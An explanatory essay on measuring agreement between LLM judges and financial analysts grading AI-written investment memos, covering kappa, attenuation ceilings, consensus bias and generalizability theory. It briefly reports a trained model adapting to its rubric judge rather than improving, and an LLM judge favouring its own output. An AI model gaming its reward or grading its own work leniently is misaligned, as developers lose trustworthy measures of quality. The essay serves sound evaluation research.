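# Disagreement Among Financial Analysts and the Reliability of Rubric Grading

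## What is graded, who grades it, and how agreement is counted

Financial analysts write reports that help people decide whether to buy, sell or lend. AI systems built on large language models (LLMs, programs trained to produce text) now draft the same kinds of report, and the people who build or buy these systems need to know how good the drafts are. A common method is to have a second LLM grade each draft against a list of criteria, called a rubric. Finance professionals grade a sample of the same drafts, and the developers publish how closely the LLM's grades match the professionals' grades. This figure is hard to interpret because two professionals may grade the same report differently.

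### The reports

An investment memo argues for or against one deal. In *FrontierFinance*, Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write one about a buyout of the games company Electronic Arts. The memo was addressed to the investment committee of a private-equity firm (a firm that buys whole companies with its investors' money). It had to cover the business, its market, the investment thesis (the analyst's view of this deal), the terms, the risks and the points still to investigate. Committee members should be able to absorb it in 15 to 20 minutes and decide whether to make a binding offer.

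An equity research report covers a listed company for readers who may trade its shares. It typically contains an overview of the company and its industry, a recommendation with a supporting thesis, financial projections and a risk assessment (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026, *Deep FinResearch Bench*). The recommendation is to buy, hold or sell. Many reports also give a target price, which the analyst expects the share to reach within 6 to 12 months.

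A due-diligence report tests the claims behind a deal's price before the buyer is bound. It covers whether the profits are real, what debts and lawsuits come with the company, and which contracts would survive a change of owner. *BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026), a set of 928 research tasks for AI agents, includes a question of this kind about Dayforce, a software company that published an "adjusted" operating profit of $410.5 million. The agent must judge whether that figure is overstated if the software development spending Dayforce recorded as an asset is treated as a real cost. The reference answer is that it is overstated by $90.1 million, which leaves $320.4 million.

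Many of these reports are based on a financial model, a spreadsheet that sets out a company's past accounts, projects them several years ahead and converts the projections into a value. The conversion usually discounts future cash flows, which means shrinking each one by a yearly rate that reflects its risk. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates requirements that a program can check from values on which competent analysts can reasonably differ. The requirements are that historical figures match the filings, the balance sheet balances, and forecast cells hold live formulas. The values are revenue growth, profit margins, the discount rate and the target price. The paper grades a model on 56 items, of which code scores 29, numerical rules score 4, and an LLM scores 23.

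The Dayforce question shows that wording can move this line. Analysts disagree about whether capitalised software is a real cost, which is a matter of judgment. The word "if" lets the question assume an answer, so only retrieval and subtraction remain. Wang and colleagues admitted only questions for which experts could agree on one answer under a legitimate method. Someone grading a memo that ends in "buy" or "do not buy" has no such agreed answer to check it against.

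Checkable facts are not always checked. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) split 1,440 AI-written memos into 77,272 financial claims and compared each with official filings. The filings contradicted fewer than 2% of the claims, but about four in ten memos contained at least one contradicted claim. Two graders could therefore see the same errors and report very different quality if one marked each claim and the other marked the whole memo.

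### Rubrics, LLM judges and rewards

Rubrics became the usual tool for this work because an answer key does not suit it. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) argues that open-ended investment research has many parts to judge and more than one defensible analysis, and that standards vary between institutions.

In this invented example, a memo recommends that a fund buy Alder Packaging, a maker of cardboard boxes, for $500 million. It gives last year's revenue as $200 million, forecasts growth of 6% a year and discounts the cash flows at 9%. Here is a five-criterion rubric with two analysts' marks.

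| Criterion | Points | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's revenue matches the audited accounts | 1 | met | met |
| The projected balance sheet balances in every year | 1 | met | met |
| The memo gives evidence for 6% growth | 2 | met | met |
| 9% is a reasonable discount rate for this company | 2 | not met | not met |
| The recommendation follows from the valuation and the risks | 4 | met | not met |

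The two analysts agree on four of the five criteria, but the first awards 8 points out of 10 and the second awards 4 because they disagree on the criterion with the most weight.

Real rubrics are longer, and they are built in different ways. Wang and colleagues required every criterion to have a yes-or-no answer, name the exact value and period, cover a single concept, make sense without the other criteria, and carry a weight from 1 to 10. Krumdick and colleagues used graduated tiers. In their buyout rubric, a model earns 20 points if the money raised for the deal exactly equals the money spent and a visible cell confirms it, and otherwise nothing. It earns another 15 points if the ranges in a table of possible outcomes are "commercially sensible", or 10 if they are slightly too narrow or too wide. Two careful graders could easily disagree about the ranges, but they will hardly ever disagree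 about the balance check. *ICBCBench* (2026) spreads 100 points over 12 to 16 sub-dimensions, and at least three other experts review each draft rubric.

An LLM judge grades the reports in place of the analysts. It receives the task, the report and usually the rubric, and returns a verdict on each criterion or a score. This saves time, as Haque and colleagues found that one report could take a human annotator tens of hours to grade. They tested three candidate judges on reports about eight companies and compared the judges' grades with those of eight domain experts. GPT-5 matched the human grading on 80% of report pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 on about 31%, so they chose GPT-5.

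Such a figure measures judge–expert agreement. Expert–expert agreement is the same measure for two professionals who mark independently. How good an 80% match is would depend on whether two experts matched each other, say, 95% or 75% of the time, because disagreement among the experts limits how closely any judge can match them.

The same marks can also train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to a prompt, a scoring rule gives each answer a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-reward answers become more likely. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubric marks into such a number:

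$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the LLM judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. The Alder memo would score 0.8 with the first analyst's marks and 0.4 with the second's. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark out of ten, which worked somewhat better overall than the weighted sum. Their prompts came from medicine and science, so the results show that the method can work, but not how well it works on investment memos.

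Training pushes the model towards memos like this one if the judge marks like the first analyst, and away from them if it marks like the second. It can also be hard to tell a better model from one that has only adapted to its judge. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small run on instruction-following prompts in which the average rubric score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then fell. A check with a different judge pointed the same way but was inconclusive.

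### Counting agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two graders give the same mark. Its weakness is that it includes matches that happen by chance. Two graders flipping coins will agree about half the time, and two who pass nearly everything will nearly always agree, even if neither has read the report.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement that chance would produce if each grader kept their own pass rate but handed out passes at random. Then

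$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it can fall below zero.

Suppose two analysts mark 100 criteria and agree on 85, both passing 80 and both failing 5. Of the other 15, the first analyst alone passes 8 and the second alone passes 7. The first therefore passes 88 in total and the second 87, so chance agreement is 0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.7812. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812), or about 0.31. If the 15 splits stay the same but the analysts both pass 43 criteria and both fail 42, their pass rates are 51% and 50%, chance agreement is 0.50, and kappa is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70.

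| | Both pass | Both fail | Split | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly passes | 80 | 5 | 8 and 7 | 85% | 78% | 0.31 |
| Even mix | 43 | 42 | 8 and 7 | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |

The low kappa reflects some real disagreement, though critics also attribute such values to a quirk of the formula. In the first case, at least one analyst failed each of 20 criteria, but both analysts failed only 5 of those. If the purpose of grading is to find what is wrong with a memo, the two analysts are not much of a check on each other.

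Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, found the same pattern in veterinary data. Two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 dogs' left eyes (88%), and nearly all of those agreements were passes, but kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers split the same number of agreements more evenly between passes and fails, kappa rose to 0.77. They recommend reporting agreement on passes and on fails separately, alongside kappa. For the analysts in the first case, agreement was 91% on passes and 40% on fails. Kowalska and colleagues also call the usual labels for kappa values ("fair", "good") somewhat arbitrary. Kappas from sets of reports with different pass rates are not directly comparable.

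Weighted kappa measures agreement between marks on an ordered scale, where 4 against 5 is a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. With the common quadratic weights on a five-point scale, a one-point difference counts a sixteenth as much as a four-point difference. Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *ValueBlindBench*, used it to compare three LLM judges that scored short written reasons for cryptocurrency trades. Averaged over the three pairs of judges, weighted kappa was 0.72 for the total score but only 0.20 for one of the six dimensions, awareness of the portfolio's limits. These texts were very different from a company memo and no human took part, but people grading a memo can also agree well on the total while interpreting one criterion differently.

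Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of graders and any type of scale. It also allows for missing marks, which suits a panel in which no analyst reads every report, but *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* notes that at least two people must have marked each item. A low alpha does not show why graders disagree. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out that alpha, like the kappas, does not separate systematic bias from random error.

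Agreement on continuous scores, such as marks out of 100, is usually measured with the intraclass correlation. It estimates reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the reports rather than the graders. Its absolute-agreement form counts it as disagreement when one grader scores every report ten points higher than the others do, while its consistency form ignores such constant differences. Readers need to check which form a study used. *Inter-Rater Reliability of the Structured Interview of DSM-IV Personality (SIDP-IV)*, a psychiatric study, used the consistency form.

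Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It does not measure severity, a grader's tendency to mark everything high or low. Suppose one grader gives three memos 60, 70 and 80, and another gives them 70, 80 and 90. The correlation is 1, although the graders never gave the same memo the same score. The consistency form of the intraclass correlation is also 1, while the absolute-agreement form is 0.67. With a pass mark of 75, the first grader passes one memo and the second passes two.

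Krumdick and colleagues compared an LLM judge with human graders on spreadsheets built by AI agents. Giving the judge a detailed rubric raised its correlation with the human scores from 0.20 to 0.62, but it still scored the work consistently higher than the humans did. The inflation also varied between AI systems. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the researchers left Sonnet 4.6's own spreadsheets out of one comparison because the judge favoured them. Uniform inflation would not change a ranking of the systems, but it would still mislead someone deciding whether a piece of work is fit to send to a client.

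### Why returns do not settle the matter

An investment's return comes too late to show which grader was right. The Electronic Arts memo is based on projections that run to March 2031, and a developer choosing between two versions of a model cannot wait five years. If the committee turns the deal down, the fund will never have a return of its own to check.

The result is also noisy. Chang and colleagues observe that a sound thesis can look wrong for two quarters and prove right over five years. A bad short-term trade can also make money by accident. Suppose that good memos pick shares that beat the market by 5 percentage points a year, a large edge, and that a single share's return typically differs from the market's by 30 points in a year. An evaluator would need 144 independent results, each covering one share for one year, for the measured edge to be two standard errors above zero.

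Haque and colleagues scored reports against later prices, and the ranking depended on how long they waited. After three months, the buy and sell recommendations of Google's Gemini research agent had correctly predicted the direction of the price 73% of the time, compared with 65% for a professional research firm and 63% for OpenAI's agent. After six months, OpenAI's agent led with 77%, while Gemini had dropped to 62% and the professionals to 53%. Each source contributed at most about 50 reports, and fewer once "hold" recommendations are excluded. Over 50 recommendations, the hit rate from random guessing has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, so much of the change in ranking could be luck.

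Even a return free of noise would measure the decision more than the document, since a memo can reach the right answer with an invented revenue figure in it. *Herculean* (2026), which runs AI agents through investment tasks, scores their reports separately because portfolio outcomes do not directly assess the reports' quality.

Experts grading a memo must also wait to learn whether its judgments were right. Chang and colleagues conclude that a human panel should be tested like an LLM judge, not treated as the truth. That seems correct for the parts of a memo that depend on judgment, but it goes too far for the parts that can be checked. An analyst who fails the Alder memo because its balance sheet doesn't balance is right. If one analyst fails it because a 9% discount rate looks too low for a box maker and another accepts the rate, there is no comparable check to support either of them.

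## How expert disagreement limits what a judge's agreement can show

If two analysts disagree about Alder's 9% discount rate, an LLM judge can't agree with both, so even a judge that graded every memo correctly would not reach 100% agreement with the experts. The highest agreement a judge could reach, called the ceiling, can be calculated from how much the experts disagree.

A judge can agree with an expert more often than two experts agree with each other. A comparison between two experts contains the errors of both, while a comparison between an expert and a perfect judge contains only the expert's errors. If two professionals agree on 81% of criteria, a machine could therefore agree with either of them more often than that. Researchers have often made the intuitive but mistaken assumption that agreement between experts is the upper limit. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*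 (2016), which trained programs to label the mood of tweets in 13 languages, took as its main hypothesis that agreement between human labellers is roughly an upper bound on a program's performance.

### The ceiling for scores

Treat an expert's score for a report, $X$, as the sum of two parts. One part, $T$, is the average score the report would get from a large pool of similar experts. The other, $E$, is this expert's departure from that average:

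$$X = T + E$$

Reliability ($\rho$) is the variance of $T$ divided by the variance of $X$. If different experts' departures from $T$ are unrelated, two experts' scores have only $T$ in common, so the correlation between them equals $\rho$.

A judge's score, $J$, also has some correlation with $T$. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, a study of yeast, explains what random error does to such a correlation. Unrelated errors cancel out of the covariance, which measures how far two sets of scores rise and fall together. They do not cancel out of the variances, which measure how widely each set is spread. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two spreads, so the error leaves the top of the fraction alone and makes the bottom bigger. This gives

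$$r_{JX} = r_{JT}\sqrt{\rho}$$

Since $r_{JT}$ is at most 1, the judge's correlation with one expert is at most $\sqrt{\rho}$. This is Spearman's 1904 attenuation formula. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives a more general form, with the reliability of both measures under the square root. The general form matters if a judge gives different scores when it grades the same report twice.

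If the experts' reliability is 0.62, a judge's agreement with one expert can reach at most $\sqrt{0.62}$, or about 0.79, which is well above the 0.62 that two experts reach with each other. If the judge's own reliability is 0.90, this ceiling drops to about 0.75.

Averaging several experts raises the ceiling, because their errors partly cancel. The mean of three experts keeps all of $T$ but only a third of the error variance, so its reliability is 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.38/3), or 0.83. The general rule for $k$ experts is the Spearman–Brown formula:

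$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

| The score to match | Its reliability | Highest correlation for a judge | Expected correlation for one more expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Mean of three experts | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Mean of ten experts | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

The ceiling differs a great deal between tasks. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) tested a program that predicts how safe a street looks to people. The researchers randomly split the human ratings of each image in half 2,000 times, and the halves correlated at only 0.356 on average. The Spearman–Brown formula converts this to a reliability of 0.525 for the full set of ratings. The paper reports a ceiling of 0.737 for the program's correlation with those ratings, though the square root of 0.525 is nearer 0.72. A single rating had a reliability of only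 0.138, so a perfect program would correlate at about 0.37 with one person's ratings.

At the other extreme, nine people rated 300 model responses for *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), and the scores of any two raters correlated at 0.967 on average. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts a reliability of 0.996 for the mean of nine such raters, matching the figure in the paper. Even against a single rater, the highest correlation a judge could be expected to reach is about 0.98. The paper tests two LLM judges and concludes that disagreement among the raters is unlikely to explain much of any shortfall in the judges' scores.

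### The ceiling for pass/fail marks

For yes-or-no criteria, suppose that each has one right answer, that each expert finds it with probability $p$, and that the experts make their mistakes independently. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement, $A$, is

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

A perfect judge agrees with an expert exactly when the expert is right, so the ceiling is $p$. Solving for it gives

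$$p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FinResearchBench II*, had three financial analysts and three LLM judges grade AI-written financial reports on the same criteria. Two analysts agreed on 81.1% of marks on average, and a judge and an analyst agreed on 84.8%. With analyst agreement $A$ at 0.811, each analyst's accuracy $p$ is about 0.89. Out of 100 criteria, two such analysts would both be right on 80, both be wrong on 1, and disagree on the other 19. A perfect judge would agree with either of them on 89.

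The same reasoning gives an estimate of how accurate the judges were. A judge that is right with probability $q$ agrees with an expert when both are right or both are wrong:

$$qp + (1-q)(1-p) = 0.848$$

With $p$ at 0.894, $q$ is about 0.94. If the assumptions hold, the LLM judges were wrong on about 6 criteria in 100 and the analysts on about 11.

The two derivations are equivalent. When passes and fails are about equally common and graders have similar pass rates, kappa is close to $2A-1$. For the analysts this is 0.622, which equals the mean kappa that Luan and colleagues report. Taking the square root, as in the formula for scores, shows that a perfect judge's kappa with one analyst would be about 0.79, compared with the 0.694 that the LLM judges reached.

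These results depend on the published averages, one of which is doubtful. By the paper's own counts, all three analysts agreed on 3,112 of 4,052 items. On each of the other items, exactly one of the three pairs agreed, so the average agreement between two analysts is 84.5%. If that figure is right, the ceiling and the judges' implied accuracy are both about 92%. The judges would then be no better than the analysts, and almost all of the apparent gap between them would disappear.

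### What it means to match or beat the experts

Under these assumptions, a judge agrees with experts more than they agree with each other whenever it is more accurate than they are. This can happen even when nothing is wrong with the data. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed this with simulations. Two artificial labellers gave each item a yes or a no at random, with a probability that depended on one property of the item. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16. A simple statistical model trained on 1,000 of their labels agreed with them at a kappa of about 0.35, because it always gave the more likely answer instead of choosing at random.

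Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier count, across six papers, of 20 real systems that beat the agreement between their human labellers. They suggest several reasons why people kept believing in the lower ceiling. That belief makes systems look better than they are. Most older models lacked information that people used, so they did fall short of human agreement. Human agreement and system performance also tend to rise and fall together, which can make the first look like a limit on the second.

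A judge that agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other can still make errors. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tested an LLM judge that decides whether a model's response breaks a given rule. Pairs of people agreed on 88.9% of their labels, and the judge agreed with people on 86.7%. The paper correctly concludes that the judge is about as consistent with people as they are with one another, but a judge that made no errors would agree with people about 94% of the time. The implied error rates are 6% for a person and 8% for the judge. On this estimate neither was close to perfect, though 90 comparisons between people are too few to establish which was more accurate.

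### One expert or a consensus

Developers often measure a judge's agreement with a panel's majority verdict and then compare it with the agreement between two individual experts. This comparison favours the judge, because a majority verdict contains less error than one person's marks.

If three analysts are each right 89.4% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 97% of the time. A judge as accurate as one analyst would agree with the majority on 87% of criteria, while any two analysts would agree on only 81%. The judge would therefore appear six points better than the analysts despite being equally accurate. The same thing happens with scores. In the table above, a fourth expert's scores correlate at 0.72 with the mean of three experts' scores, but at 0.62 with those of any one of the three.

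The analysts' agreement rate can be inflated too. If each analyst is compared with a majority that includes their own vote, the rate rises to about 91%. An equally accurate judge from outside the panel would still get 87%, and so would look worse than the analysts.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) contains a mismatch of this kind. In that study, a program labelled people's messages to an AI as collaborative or directive. Three human labellers agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.506, which the paper treats as the ceiling. The program's kappa with their consensus was between 0.20 and 0.40, depending on the task. If the labellers made independent mistakes and the two labels were equally common, a perfect program would have reached about 0.89 against that consensus, so the actual program had much more room for improvement than the comparison with 0.506 suggests.

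The choice of target can change a result more than the choice of judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Matching at least one expert is very easy on yes-or-no marks, because either answer passes whenever the experts split. A judge that flipped coins would match at least one of the three analysts above on 64% of criteria.

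### When some criteria are harder than others

The pass/fail formula assumes that an expert is equally likely to be right on every criterion, which is rarely true. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. LLM judges matched the most common label much more often on turns where the people agreed more.

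The marks collected by Luan and colleagues follow the same pattern. The analysts split on 16.6% of the items where the three LLM judges were unanimous and 60.2% of the items where the judges were not. If everyone's mistakes were independent and all items were equally difficult, the two percentages would be about the same.

The ceiling is lower when some criteria are harder than others. In the most extreme case, every analyst is right on 62.2% of criteria and guesses on the other 37.8%. Two analysts then agree on all of the first group and half of the second, or 81.1% of criteria. A perfect judge agrees with each analyst at the same rate for the same reason, so the ceiling is also 81.1%. In this one case, the old belief that agreement between experts is the ceiling is correct.

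Real tasks fall between the two cases, so an expert–expert agreement of 81.1% gives a ceiling between 81% and 89%, provided the experts are right at least half the time on every criterion. In a simulation by Richie and colleagues, the square-root formula gives a limit of 0.40 for a kappa of 0.16, but no model could have done much better than 0.35, because many of the items were close to a coin toss.

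Uneven difficulty also weakens majority voting. If the analysts and the judges made independent mistakes at the rates estimated above, the two groups' majority votes would agree on about 96% of items, but they agreed on 90.4%. A vote among three people helps little when each is guessing and not at all when all three make the same mistake.

### When there is no single right answer

The formulas can give the same numbers even when no analyst has made a mistake. Suppose analysts belong to two equally large camps that hold different but defensible views, and the camps differ on 37.8% of criteria. Two analysts from the same camp always agree, and two from different camps agree on 62.2% of criteria, so average agreement is again 81.1%. The formula would still give each analyst an accuracy of 89%, even though the disputed criteria have no single correct answer.

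A judge's average agreement also doesn't show whether it consistently sides with one camp. A judge that always sided with the first camp would agree with its members on every criterion and with the others on 62.2%, for an average of 81.1%. A judge that picked a camp at random for each disputed criterion would have the same average, but a fund that belonged to the first camp would find the first judge far more useful.

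A judge whose standard falls between those of two experts can agree with both more often than the formula allows. For example, if 100 memos are ranked by how well they support their growth forecasts, a strict analyst might pass the best 40 and a lenient analyst the best 60, so they agree on 80. A judge that passes the best 50 agrees with each of them on 90, which is above the 89% ceiling the formula gives for 80% agreement. The formula treats each expert as a random draw from a large pool, so it can fail when the comparison involves two particular people with fixed standards.

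Richie and colleagues found the same effect in a second set of simulations. When the two labellers had different thresholds for saying yes, the trained model learned a compromise between them. The further apart the thresholds were, the more the model's agreement exceeded that of the labellers. The model's agreement was still higher in a setting that the paper calls realistic, where the labellers' kappa was 0.61, their standards differed slightly, and the model lacked some of the information they used. It was lower when the model lacked more of that information and the labellers were consistent and shared a standard. A judge can therefore achieve high agreement by taking a position between the experts. Whether that position is sensible depends on the criterion. A moderate standard for evidence may suit everyone, but there may be no sensible middle position between two theories of what a company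 is worth.

### When the experts share a mistake

Experts who trained the same way may all overlook the same error. Suppose the Alder memo counts the sale of a warehouse as ordinary profit, and every analyst misses this. They will all mark the profit figure as sound, and their agreement will go up.

A shared mistake of this kind can reverse the ranking of two judges. Suppose the analysts all make the same mistake on 10% of criteria, any mistakes they make on the rest are independent, and they agree with each other on 81.1% overall. A perfect judge would agree with an analyst on only 79%, less than the analysts agree with each other. A judge that made the shared mistake but was otherwise perfect would agree on 89%. The agreement figures would not reveal the problem, and adding more analysts would not fix it, since a majority of any size would repeat the mistake.

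*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows that agreement between labellers puts an upper limit on their accuracy, even when nobody knows the right answers. Their average accuracy cannot exceed the square root of their average agreement, counting each labeller's perfect agreement with themselves. This requires only that one labeller being right does not make another less likely to be right. The limit still holds when labellers share mistakes, because shared mistakes raise agreement and so only make the limit looser.

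The second result, about the model acting as judge, is more fragile. The judge's agreement with the consensus is a lower bound on its accuracy, provided that, when the consensus is wrong, the judge is more likely to be right than to give the same wrong answer. For yes-or-no marks, this means the judge must be right on more than half of the criteria that the panel gets wrong. A judge that had learned the analysts' habits would fail this condition.

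Xu and colleagues tested their conditions on pictures of coloured shapes, where people had to pick the most common colour or shape. Both conditions held, but the margin was small for the weaker of two models on the shape task. That model was right on 58% of the pictures that the human labels got wrong. They then applied the method to a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another. The average labeller could be at most 90.4% accurate on this test, and the best model agreed with the consensus on 91.9%, so they classed the model as probably superhuman. They advise anyone who uses the method to collect some labels known to be correct and check the conditions on them.

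From the marks reported by Luan and colleagues, this method can't determine whether the analysts or the LLM panel were more accurate, because the ranges it gives overlap. The average analyst's accuracy is at most 93%, and the accuracy of the panel's majority is at least 90.4% if the condition about shared mistakes holds. The estimate of 94% for the judges and 89% for the analysts relied on the much stronger assumption that mistakes are independent.

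LLM judges can also share mistakes with one another. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), people and models labelled the later outcomes of astronomy research questions, such as whether anyone had answered them. The human readers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.17, while two leading models from different companies agreed at 0.60. If the models had shared only correct answers, their kappas with the human readers would have been around 0.3. Instead, one reader's kappa was no higher than 0.17 with anyone, and the models' kappas with the expert reader were only slightly above 0.17. The models probably shared a way of interpreting the labels that the people did not. A panel of three LLM judges may therefore provide far fewer than three independent opinions.

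### When the judge and the experts share a taste

A judge and an expert may both give higher marks to long or polished reports, regardless of the quality of the analysis. The attenuation formula assumes that the judge's scores are unrelated to the expert's errors, and that assumption fails if they share this preference.

Suppose all the experts favor long reports. Quality accounts for 45% of the variation in each expert's scores, length for 17%, and individual error for 38%. The experts' scores correlate at 0.62 with each other because they all reflect both quality and length. A judge that measured quality perfectly and ignored length would correlate at $\sqrt{0.45}$, or 0.67, with one expert. A judge that also rewarded length as much as the experts do would reach 0.79. That is well above the highest correlation possible from measuring quality alone, and a developer choosing by agreement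 would pick the second judge.

Now suppose that only one of the two analysts likes long reports. Their scores still correlate at 0.62, now entirely because both reward quality, and length accounts for a further 20% of the variation in the first analyst's scores. A judge that rewards length as the first analyst does can reach a correlation of 0.91 with that analyst, far above the ceiling of 0.79, but would reach only 0.68 with the second. A developer who tested the judge against the first analyst alone would have no reason to suspect that both favor long reports.

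A result above the ceiling is therefore a reason to look for something besides the quality of the reports that influences both the judge and the experts. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) makes a similar point about programs that detect controversial topics. It simulates human labellers to find the highest score that a dataset can support. It argues that a program scoring higher than a reasonable model of a human may have learned the noise in the labels, so the higher score does not show that the program is better.

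A score at or below the ceiling doesn't guarantee that a judge is grading well either. The judge in the first example rewarded length and still scored 0.79, exactly the maximum the formula allows.

### A limit on measurement

The ceiling limits a judge's measured agreement with the experts' marks, but not how accurate the judge is. The perfect judge in the pass/fail example is right on every criterion, yet it agrees with one analyst on only 89% of them. The same judge would agree with the majority of three analysts on 97%.

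Dividing the observed correlation by $\sqrt{\rho}$ is meant to remove the effect of the experts' errors. In *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, Schumacker repeats cautions from Muchinsky (1996) that the correction does not improve the measurements or substitute for precise ones, and that a corrected correlation is not directly comparable with an uncorrected one. The correction can help show whether a correlation is low because the scores contain a lot of error or because the two sets of scores are only weakly related.

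The correction is also unstable in small samples. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, a paper on psychological tests, reports a simulation in which the true correlation was 0.80. The corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can be above 1. A judge's result corrected with a reliability estimated from a few dozen memos is likely to have a wide margin of error.

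Treating the measured limit on agreement as a limit on quality can lead people to stop using a dataset too early. Richie and colleagues describe researchers who built a new dataset of word similarities because models had reached the level of human agreement on the old ones. If that level was not the ceiling, the old datasets could still have distinguished better models from worse ones. Xu and colleagues cite Goldberg's 1970 finding that a model trained to copy experts' predictions could predict more accurately than the experts did. Goldberg could establish this because the predictions could be checked against outcomes. Measuring only the model's agreement with the experts would not have revealed it.

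When experts disagree almost completely, a judge's agreement with them can show very little. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* concludes from its kappa of 0.17 that no judge, human or model, can be validated against such labels. It proposes using fewer labels, setting conditions that a reader can check, and measuring how well humans agree before scoring a judge. Averaging scores from a very large panel could still produce a stable target, but that target would be the panel's average opinion, including any mistakes and tastes its members share.

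The ceiling does not limit the quality of the memos either. Two analysts may disagree on whether 9% is a reasonable rate for Alder because the memo gives no reason for it. A better memo could compare Alder with similar companies and satisfy both of them. The analysts would then agree more, which would raise the ceiling.

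## Error, severity, style and thesis as separate causes of disagreement

The ceiling formulas combine every reason an expert's score differs from the average into one error term. That is enough to work out how often a judge can match the experts, but not to decide what to do about their disagreement. The two analysts who marked the Alder memo disagreed about whether its recommendation follows from the valuation and the risks. The analyst who failed the memo on this criterion may have noticed a contradiction that the other missed, mark every memo harshly, expect demand for cardboard to fall, or distrust any valuation built on forecast growth. A developer would want to correct a missed contradiction and adjust for harshness, but might want to keep differences in how people invest.

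### Splitting a grade into parts

Generalizability theory, which comes from educational measurement, divides the error term by source. A simple version for memos splits the variance of the grades into four parts:

$$\sigma^2_X = \sigma^2_{\text{report}} + \sigma^2_{\text{severity}} + \sigma^2_{\text{reaction}} + \sigma^2_{\text{occasion}}$$

The report part is how much the memos differ in the average grade they would get from a large pool of graders. Severity is how much the graders differ in the average grade they give. Reaction is a grader's lasting tendency to score a particular memo higher or lower than the memo's average and the grader's severity would predict. The occasion part is whatever changes when the same grader marks the same memo again, including slips and tiredness.

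*Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements* (Shavelson, 1991) gives a fuller version with 31 parts, using invented data in which observers time soldiers handling a revolver on different occasions and at different test stations. The variance is 2.45 for the observers' average times and 8.75 for their differing reactions to particular soldiers. An observer who is slow with the stopwatch adds time to every soldier, which matters if the soldiers must beat a fixed limit. Differing reactions can also change which soldier is fastest.

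The theory therefore has two measures of reliability, which match the consistency and absolute-agreement forms of the intraclass correlation. Relative reliability shows how well grades rank the memos. If the same $k$ analysts each grade every memo once, it is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{report}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{report}} + (\sigma^2_{\text{reaction}} + \sigma^2_{\text{occasion}})/k}$$

Absolute reliability shows how well the grades themselves can be trusted, so severity also counts as error:

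$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{report}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{report}} + (\sigma^2_{\text{severity}} + \sigma^2_{\text{reaction}} + \sigma^2_{\text{occasion}})/k}$$

A fund needs relative reliability if it wants to pick the best of ten memos, but absolute reliability if it circulates every memo scoring above 75. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, works through an invented case in which two raters grade each writer's essays on three topics. The variance between writers is 0.25. Relative error is 0.09 and absolute error is 0.12, with the extra 0.03 coming from differences in the raters' severity and the topics' difficulty. Relative reliability is 0.74 and absolute reliability is 0.68.

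Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein made similar distinctions in their book *Noise* (2021), which is about unwanted variation in judgments of the same problem. Their level noise is severity. Their pattern noise covers graders' reactions to particular cases, and occasion noise is the part of it that comes from passing causes. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article for cancer doctors, gives the book's equations:

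$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

$$\text{noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2$$

In the memo equation, squared level noise is the severity part, and squared pattern noise is the sum of the reaction and occasion parts. The equation has no term for bias, which is the average error. If every analyst overlooks the warehouse sale in Alder's profits, they all grade the memo too high, and the extra points count as part of the memo's quality in the equation.

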